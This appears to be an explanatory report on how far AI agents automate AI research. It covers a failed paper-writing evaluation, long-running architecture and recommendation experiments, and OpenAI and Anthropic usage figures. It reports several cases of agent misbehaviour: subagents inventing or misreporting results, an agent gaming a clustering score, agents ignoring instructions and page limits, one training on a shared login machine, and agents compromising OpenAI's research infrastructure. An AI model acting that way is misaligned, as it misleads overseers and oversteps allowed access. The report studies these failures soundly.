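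The agents often ran into such obstacles and overcame all but one, a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the session. Kirgis and colleagues patched the scaffold to restart the agent with a short summary of the error. These restarts happened 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in the Personas project. They also granted the extension and asked for a more readable rewrite of both papers. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 coauthors who answered a survey expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. The same group was more optimistic about the research, giving a median 30% chance that an agent would produce a paper its graders would at least weakly accept.

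The agents' records were also reliable. The agents dropped their ambitious initial claims when the experiments failed, and every result in the papers could be reproduced from their code. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught the error each time. However, one agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository.

### Why the graders rejected both papers

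Neither paper came close to acceptance:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none of them gave a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In Nguyen's own experience these particular signals do fail, which agrees with the agent's results but doesn't justify its general conclusion. The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. This alarm beat two published methods on artificially altered data, but Nguyen found it close to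 a copy of earlier work. On data that had changed naturally, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The Personas agent chose five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words in the output. David Africa, who graded this paper, pointed out that the measure was potentially circular. The agent also conceded that, in its main comparison, its method was no better than an existing one of equal capacity. Africa did see some value in a side result. Training a model narrowly on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

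Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. The most basic was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. Both graders thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents dismissed the ambitious hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings.

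The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run a better experiment.

The agents also did not backtrack effectively. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and could have started again with a fresh subagent, but it never revised its approach.

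The agents' poor awareness of their time and budgets made this worse. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its model budget, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. One of the two agents declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early and later ignores it. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them at NeurIPS. One agent never used the paid review it had been given.

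To check whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite trouble with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate on a larger scale or for writing. It did find and use a dataset that had changed naturally, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The experiments were still too small, and the paper still lacked a new contribution. The published reviews cover only the two Claude papers, so there is no score to compare for Sol's.

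### How far the CRUX result reaches

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents produced an acceptable paper 30% of the time, both attempts would fail 49% of the time. The logs are more informative than the verdicts, because the papers failed by a wide margin and in similar ways across both questions and two models.

A more obvious weakness is that the graders were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers. In a side note that he said he would leave out of a review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an objection a stranger would not have had. But the main criticisms were about hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow, and the reviewing subagent, which had no rival paper, made similar ones. Its verdict was usually a weak reject, so the human graders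 may have been harsher than strangers. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. That doubt could have influenced which questions they chose and how they read the logs. The core team attributes the failures to a lack of creativity, but some coauthors attribute them to faulty reasoning or to getting locked into an early belief. The engineering result was better than most of the group had predicted, which counts against a strong bias.

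No person attempted either question under the same conditions. The original teams took months and used far more GPU time, and a good researcher with six days might also have written a poor paper. The agents did not use their full budgets, which suggests that time was not their main constraint, although a person would have known to treat six days as short. The rules also required a paper, so an agent that found nothing could report that only by writing up a negative result.

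A better scaffold might help, and eleven of the twelve people surveyed thought this was at least possible. More reasoning certainly helped. In trial runs without the extra reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 to study those runs and improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the underlying problems.

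The models matter more, because both have since been surpassed and results on narrower tests such as RE-Bench have dated quickly. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They planned further shadow evaluations on more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their result is best read as a description of models from mid-2026, not as evidence that the weakness will last.

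It is also uncertain how much AI progress depends on this kind of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, accepts that agents can speed up progress on narrow, measurable goals such as efficiency, but predicts that this will not lead to explosive progress. The experiment did not test that prediction. A company could gain a great deal from agents that only improve known methods, as long as people keep supplying the research questions.

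### Ten weeks of architecture experiments

Agents have worked for much longer on questions with a clear score. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent about ten weeks to improve an unusual image-recognition model. Most image-recognition models use attention, a mechanism for comparing parts of the input, to relate places in an image. This one could use attention only to relate channels, the features a model computes across the whole image, so standard recipes did not apply directly.

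The agent proposed one change at a time, edited the code, submitted a job to a shared cluster and ended its turn. An outside signal started its next turn when the job left the queue. As in autoresearch, it kept only the changes that improved the score. It submitted about 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The median substantial run took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The agent's first change, adding a feedforward layer, accounted for 21.4 of those 26.9 points. Such layers are a routine component of this family of models, so most of the gain came from filling a gap in a weak starting design. Progress then slowed sharply. The agent kept nine of its first 13 changes but only six of the next 29.

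People got the agent making progress again by giving it access to research papers and permission to make structural changes to the code. The share of its proposals that changed the code, rather than only adjusting settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Its instructions changed at the same time, so the effect of the papers alone is unclear. The agent's gains per successful change did not grow, but it had new kinds of change to try.

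In the final stage, the agent moved to ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, and kept two of 18 changes. Accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. A difference that small could be chance, and the agent did not propose on its own to repeat runs with different random starting values. Its log from this stage contains reminders to switch to a fundamentally different design, but after each one the agent tried another variation on the current design.

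Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions, from the original brief to the decision to stop. They call them all strategic and credit the agent with every choice of experiment, code change and interpretation. The division is less clear than that, because they gave the agent five example directions before the ImageNet stage, and it went on to try adaptations of all five. People also had to tell it to recheck its training settings when the data changed. Mixup, a technique that blends training images together, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, a version with more categories.

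The agent used the cluster with mixed success. One job crashed at the start because the software that coordinates several GPUs detected an unused part of the model. The agent diagnosed the problem, fixed it with one line of code and resubmitted the job. At other times it mistook queued jobs for running ones, or tried to train on the login machine shared by all the cluster's users. People corrected these mistakes by rewriting the agent's instructions, usually after the problem had occurred.

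### More than 220 experiments at Amazon

The cost of such mistakes depends on the size of the experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of running autoresearch on two systems for Amazon's book recommendations. The retrieval system finds books that a customer is likely to buy next, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The clustering system sorts books into a hierarchy of similar titles, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. One retrieval experiment cost about 760 times as much as one clustering experiment.

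Both systems improved on versions that engineers had tuned by hand:

| | Retrieval system | Clustering system |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' work on the earlier version | 4 engineer-weeks | 2–3 days |
| Agent's experiments | more than 60 | more than 150 |
| Score before | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best score after | 6.90% | 0.735 |
| Improvement | 1.82 times | 2.1 times |

The retrieval score measures how often the customer's next purchase is among the six closest books. The 6.90% comes from the most favourable of 11 test dates, and the average over all 11 was 6.18%, 1.63 times the earlier score. The clustering score measures how similar the books in each group are. Both are offline measures, and Amazon had only begun to try the results on customers.

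Computing problems consumed much of the effort. They ruined 18% of the retrieval experiments. In one case, a bug in the multi-GPU code ran 70 million calculations on a single GPU for more than ten hours. In the worst run of the clustering system, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program kept hitting its ten-minute limit, and the agent carried on until a person stepped in. The CRUX agent, by contrast, repaired its crashing GPU machines. The models may partly explain the difference, since the retrieval system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write its code.

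Chandran and colleagues added a second agent to the retrieval system to correct each training program before it started. This agent ran on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, and on its first use it fixed 14 bugs, including three in the multi-GPU code. An earlier version, in which the reviewing agent described the bugs and left the first agent to fix them, broke down when the reviewer sent 14 unreadable messages in a row. The clustering experiments took little compute, so it was enough to undo a change after it failed.

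Memory was a problem in both systems. The clustering agent tested a training length of 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at least six times, even though its instructions included a note that this length did not work and should not be tried again. It justified each repeat by saying that circumstances had changed.

Both agents also got stuck making small adjustments. In the retrieval system, a third agent watched for this and suggested a new direction when progress stalled. Its most useful suggestion was to represent each book by what customers bought alongside it, which raised the score from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments. In the clustering system, people chose new directions between runs, and the best result came after they decided to combine data on customers' behaviour and the books' content.

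People also had to make sure the work still served its purpose. The clustering agent found it could raise its score by creating ever smaller groups, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. Engineers added a limit and further measures of usefulness, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three main criteria at once. The engineers concluded that the criteria conflicted and solved the problem with a separate program outside the model. The failed runs were useful because they had covered the alternatives thoroughly.

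The earlier retrieval system covered only the 17% of books that customers had bought together with another book. While working on something else, the agent found this gap and, without being asked, designed a way to place the remaining books using their text. Coverage rose 5.8-fold in one experiment. The agent could find the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

### How much time the agents saved

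Liu's estimate for Luna comes to about four person-weeks, if both researchers would have worked on nothing else. It is one employee's guess at how long people would have taken to do the work, and it leaves out any time people spent preparing the prompt and checking the result. It also does not imply that OpenAI released Luna two weeks sooner, since other parts of the launch may have taken longer.

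Chandran and colleagues estimate that they saved about eight engineer-weeks, but their calculation is hard to accept. It adds up the manual effort that 220 experiments would have required, and it counts the agents' failed and repeated experiments. The agents tested 100 epochs six times, which an engineer who remembered that it did not work would not have done. The calculation as described also doesn't subtract the time people spent building the system, rewriting its instructions and redirecting the research. The improvements over the hand-tuned versions don't establish a time saving either, because the agents searched for far longer than the engineers had.

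Safdar and Saadeldin did not compare their agent with a person or claim that it was cheaper. They report that about 90% of the ten weeks was spent waiting in the queue or training, so an agent that thought and wrote code instantly would have finished at most 1.11 times as fast. A person might have responded more slowly to each finished job, particularly at night, but might also have needed fewer than 150 jobs.

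The published cases are also a selected sample. Luna became known because Sol succeeded, whereas the success rate for launching runs without help was 35% in OpenAI's later records. Those successes still save a company some work, but someone has to check which runs succeeded.

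## Records of agent use inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' internal records are less selective than case reports because they include everyday failures as well as notable successes. OpenAI published two accounts of how agents affect its research, in September and November 2026. Anthropic published one in June and released further figures in the autumn. Outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and both companies sell the agents they describe. But some of the figures are unflattering, and all come from the work that produces leading models.

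OpenAI uses the word "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its records cover most of these researchers' use of agents.

### Success rates by task length

OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. These rates count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

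An automated classifier, which OpenAI described in September, produced the figures. An AI agent examines the tasks that researchers gave to other agents and looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and its chart of success over time omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

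Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier examines 100 tasks, cannot judge 20 of them, and finds that 37 of the other 80 succeeded. The measured rate is then 46%, but the true rate would be 37% if all 20 unclear tasks had failed and 57% if all had succeeded. The classifier can also make mistakes, for example by accepting flawed work that looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete assignments can contain errors that take people substantial work to correct.

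The rates also depend on what people choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. For example, if agents succeeded at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, the overall rate would be 23% when 5% of delegated tasks were routine and 46% when 43% were, even if no model had improved. A shift that large is unlikely within one band of task lengths, but a smaller one could account for some of the rise.

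Researchers may have begun delegating more of both harder and easier tasks. OpenAI found that they were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. But between January and August, agents also did much more monitoring of training runs and answering of technical questions, the tasks at which they succeed most often, and this would raise the average. Running old and new models on the same sample of past tasks would separate the effect of changes in the models from the effect of changes in the tasks.

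Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Similar data from Google give about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and by faults in the agents' tools, rather than by the model.

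Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's benchmark times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant code may work up to ten times as fast. Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold, so this difference in speed cannot explain all of it. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can score, whereas real requests are often vague. Naam adds that OpenAI updated its method between September and November, so a difference between the two accounts could reflect a change in measurement rather than a change in ability.

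In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents often needed that direction. In the six months covered by the September account, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of tasks of that length alone.

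A success rate below 50% can still save time. If a task would take a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating it saves 1.38 hours on average, or about 53 minutes after subtracting half an hour to write the request and check the result. At March's 23%, the net saving would have been about 11 minutes, so doubling the success rate makes the saving almost five times as large. This assumes that a person can recognise a failure within that half hour. If checking takes an hour and a half, delegating loses time even at October's 46%.

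### Why agents monitor runs better than they launch them

Success varies even more by the kind of task. A summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), supplies two of the five rates in this table:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
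| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

TechRadar gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI calls this pattern a "jagged frontier", meaning that agents are good at some kinds of work and unreliable at others that may seem no harder. The term does not explain the gap between monitoring and launching, and the explanations that follow are inferences from how training jobs work.

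One likely cause is that a launch requires many things to be right at once. The agent must choose the correct code version, data, settings, number of GPUs and checkpoint, and have permission to use them. If a launch has ten such steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right in only 35% of launches. Monitoring may involve just two or three steps, such as reading the measurements and deciding whether they look normal. At the same 90% rate, an agent would get both of two steps right 81% of the time.

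Monitoring may also be easier to score well on. A training run is healthy most of the time, so an agent that reports no problem is usually correct. If the agent misses a subtle fault, such as slightly wrong numbers from a damaged chip, the classifier may miss it too. A bad launch is easier to notice because the job crashes or somebody has to correct it. The 79% is therefore stronger evidence that agents can report on ordinary runs than that they can catch rare faults.

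Rules and permissions could also lower the launching rate. A large run uses expensive hardware, so a person may want to approve it first. If the classifier counts that approval as an intervention, the agent fails the test even when its work was correct. OpenAI tightened security in its research environments in July and August, which may have added steps that agents could not complete alone.

The 35% also seems low next to the results on small rented machines, which may be because the agents in the CRUX project and on *PostTrainBench* could retry. If each attempt to start a job succeeds 35% of the time and attempts are independent, an agent that can make five attempts will get the job running 88% of the time. A failed attempt on one GPU may take a few minutes. On a large cluster, it may require another wait in the queue and waste many GPU-hours, so a person is likely to step in sooner.

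Agents on small machines usually have administrator rights and use public software, which appears in their training data. OpenAI's researchers work with private code that changes often and with clusters that many teams share. A problem like Lablup's storage bottleneck would never arise on a single machine. The unfamiliar code may also help explain the low rate for serving software. To test these explanations, OpenAI would need to break down failed launches by cause and run size.

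Agents can fail at most serving tasks and still contribute to a change worth a lot of money, provided that engineers can tell good changes from bad ones. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the company's serving software and cut the total cost of serving models by 20%. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording how much of the improvement came from Sol.

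### Troubleshooting and the support channel

OpenAI also has evidence that agents are replacing human technical support. The number of new posts per day fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and OpenAI doesn't know of any other channel staffed by people that these questions moved to. Attendance at office hours also declined, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time improving its systems.

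Other changes could also have reduced the number of posts:

- Researchers may have asked colleagues privately.
- The infrastructure or its documentation may have improved, so that fewer things went wrong or needed explaining.
- Staff may have become more familiar with the systems.
- The summer restrictions on training may have reduced the number of jobs that could fail.

However, experiments per active experimenter were rising over the same year, which would normally lead to more requests for help. The use of agents for technical questions was also growing, and agents answered 72% of these questions successfully. These records make it likely that agents took over a substantial part of the support work. They do not show how much faster research became, because a post could be about a two-minute question or a fault that had stopped a project for a week.

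In *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (2026), OpenAI describes a separate system that troubleshoots the software behind ChatGPT, not training jobs. Whenever a slowdown in a service triggers an alert, an agent investigates, records its findings and proposes a fix. An engineer reviews the fix, and after it goes live another agent checks whether the speed has returned to normal.

In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600, or roughly 35%. Some of the other alerts may have been false alarms or duplicates, so the remaining cases were not necessarily failures. At about 17 investigations a day, the agents can follow up on alerts that engineers would not have had time for. As at AMD, much of the agents' skill came from people. OpenAI's performance team had written its investigation method into reusable instructions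 and tested them on past slowdowns before automating the process.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a repair Claude made on the company's training systems. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days.

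One bad setting was stopping work across a large cluster, so fixing it may have saved far more than two days of one engineer's time if many researchers were waiting. But this is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish, and the two days is an estimate of how long a person would have taken to do the same work.

Faster help can also weaken ties between colleagues. One Anthropic employee said that small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running, used to create those ties. Claude is quicker and needs no favour in return, but each question to Claude replaces a conversation with a colleague. If such conversations also spread knowledge of the systems, fewer people may be able to step in when the agents fail.

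### Agent use, experiments and computing power

Agents at OpenAI now run for more hours than its researchers work. Until June 2026, total agent runtime in the research organisation was below total human working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The November figures put the October average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. That is about 46 hours of runtime a day, equivalent to two agents per researcher running almost around the clock. The August and October figures have different denominators, so their ratio is not an exact growth rate.

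Researchers increasingly run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds had at least four running simultaneously at peak times, and over 10% had at least 16. Their spending, calculated at the prices OpenAI charges customers, also rose quickly:

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | more than $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | more than $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

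Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) estimates the recent growth. The median in the table quadrupled in about two months, which fits that rate. OpenAI's staff survey suggests researchers value this access highly. But hours and spending don't measure what the agents achieved. An agent that watches a healthy training run overnight may add many hours of runtime while doing very little, and an agent that repeats a failed approach uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately.

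Growth in agents' output is even harder to interpret. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a 124-fold rise for the typical research employee since December. Most of this growth reflects a move from chatbots, which give short answers, to agents that write, test and rewrite code for hours, so it does not show how much faster research became.

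The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress. In August, OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Codex use spread as this number rose, but the company's computing power also grew significantly over the same period. If computing power per researcher doubles and experiments stay the same size, researchers can run twice as many without any help from agents. OpenAI does not separate the effect of Codex from the effect of added computing power.

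The measure also counts a five-minute test the same as a week-long run, unless OpenAI adjusts for size. Agents make small experiments especially easy to start, so the average experiment may have become less informative. The record also came in a month when OpenAI was restricting work on its strongest model, so a high number of experiments does not rule out obstacles to the most important research.

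OpenAI could measure the agents' contribution by comparing researchers with similar computing budgets who started using agents at different times. It could also count experiments whose results changed a later model. This count would be slower and more subjective than counting jobs, but it would exclude repeated experiments and those whose results nobody used.

### How the summer restrictions moved GPUs

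Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provide indirect evidence on whether computing power limits its research. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the container service it used for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

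Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. Some jobs resumed under stronger controls and others remained on hold. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the GPU allocation for experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures. A computing environment can therefore limit research even at a company with a very large supply of chips. The main obstacle here was a deliberate restriction on how researchers could use the GPUs, which no agent should have been able to undo.

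On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and moved work on the model into more secure environments. Over the next week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models had already been using nearly three times as many GPUs as Astra-class models. Total allocation in the reinforcement learning jobs OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets the change as substitution and cites reports from staff who found other uses for the GPUs.

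That interpretation supports the view that computing power is scarce. If researchers had already been running every experiment they wanted, many of the freed GPUs would have stayed idle. They apparently had other useful jobs waiting, so they would probably also find quick uses for GPUs that agents recover by repairing failed jobs. This is weaker evidence of how much the extra work is worth, because the replacement jobs may have been much less important. GPU allocation also doesn't measure how well jobs use the hardware they receive.

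The two episodes had different effects because the restrictions differed. In July, a service that many kinds of training relied on was shut down, and total use fell. In August, only one class of model faced additional restrictions, and the GPUs moved to other models. This difference matters for proposals to slow AI development, because a limit on one model might delay that model while freeing computing power for others. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company published these figures.

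OpenAI's staffing also changed. From January to September, the workweeks it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77%, through both new hires and transfers from other work. The growth sped up after the July incident. These staffing changes make it harder to attribute any rise or fall in research output to agents alone.

### Who came up with the ideas

Agents could do most of the coding even if people still supplied every important idea. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas in two recent models had come from. The researchers said that people came up with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and that AI models helped implement them. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers said the same about GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

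The pretraining researchers described a change with GPT-6.2 Astra. They had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Another came up with the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in generating ideas for long.

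These accounts are evidence that agents have begun to contribute to research ideas at OpenAI, but they cannot show how large the contribution is. People may remember their own insights better than an agent's suggestions, or credit an agent with an idea they would have reached anyway. Ideas also take time to appear in a released model, so some of those in GPT-6 Astra probably date from when researchers were using much weaker agents.

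Records of agent use support the same conclusion. High-level planning made up a very small share of the tokens agents produced between January and August. But token counts understate the importance of planning, whoever does it, because a decision that can be stated in a few words may take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By*, OpenAI attributes its faster pretraining progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The article also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models. This fits the researchers' accounts, in which AI has only recently begun to contribute ideas and its contribution is still limited.

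Anthropic has more systematically tested one part of research judgement, choosing what to do next. Its staff took sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took an unproductive detour, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the AI's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

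Every example came from a moment when the researcher had made a poor choice, so this does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either percentage. It suggests that newer models are getting better at spotting unproductive directions, although the judge may favour suggestions from models similar to itself.

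Anthropic also describes a project on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, in which agents designed every experiment. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's result alone and the result of training the strong model on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

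People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic uses in its products. Like the ten-week architecture project, this success depended on a clear score. It is a better example of independent experiment design than Sol's work on Luna, but it gives little evidence on whether agents can recognise which questions are worth studying.

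### Anthropic's code and work shares

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

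In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The increase from 80% in May may be smaller than it appears. Anthropic's leaders had already publicly estimated by June that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, though they included scripts and experimental code that the 80% figure excluded. Claude's share of the lines also doesn't measure its share of the work, since an engineer may spend a day deciding what a program should do and then ask Claude to write it in ten minutes.

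Anthropic also estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Infobae explains "leads" as meaning that Claude can do most of a task while a person supervises, which closely matches a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude did not perform any of the measured tasks fully autonomously.

By Amdahl's law, if that 26% of the work took no human time and nothing else changed, research would proceed at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain from this work should be smaller because people still supervise it. But Claude also helps with many of the tasks that people lead, so the total gain could be larger. The rise from under 1% in six months is remarkable, but some of it may come from tasks where a modest improvement was enough to move Claude from helping substantially to leading.

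Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly completed the work without needing correction. Because the judge and the agent come from the same family of models, the judge may miss the same errors as the agent. The 76% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person.

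Some of Claude's work would not have been done without it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have been likely to spend that long on it, so Anthropic did not save four years of work. The project's value is the benefit of having fewer errors, which may be worth much more or much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

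Large speedups on a test of training code are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as real-world gains, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains leading models.

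Writing code faster can also create delays elsewhere. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. People could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it, so review became a bottleneck. Employees also generated more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

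Estimates of Anthropic's gain from AI shrink as they get closer to measuring research progress. Code per engineer rose eightfold, which the company says almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. The staff survey gave a fourfold gain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of* (2026) summarises the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judged that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

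An eightfold increase in coding speed is consistent with that judgement. By Amdahl's law, it would double the speed of research only if coding had previously made up at least 57% of the work. The rest of the work includes choosing experiments, waiting for GPUs and deciding which results to trust. Anthropic's engineers also now spend more of their time reviewing code they did not write.

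## Surveys and trials of how much faster researchers work

Company records can show how many tasks agents finish, but not how long researchers would have taken without them. Estimating that requires either asking the researchers or randomly withholding AI from some of their work and comparing how long tasks take with and without it. Survey respondents report large gains, but in the only randomised trial covered here with a statistically clear result, from early 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower.

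### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

For its November 2026 account, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's headcount. The sample was 101 people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

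Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so each person is 1.67 times as productive. The gain to research is smaller if research also depends on computing power. Suppose that σ = 1, so that effort is a weighted product of labour and computing power. The two trades, which leave a team with 70% of its computing power or 60% of its staff, then reduce effort equally if computing power has a weight of about 0.59, close to the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill used. With that weight, 0.7^0.59 and 0.6^0.41 both come to about 0.81. On this reading, agents raise a team's research effort by a factor of 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

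The question was hypothetical, so respondents did not actually have to give up colleagues or GPUs. Three months is also a short time. Researchers who have stopped writing code by hand would work badly for a while if they lost their agents, so their answers may reflect this temporary disruption as well as the agents' lasting value.

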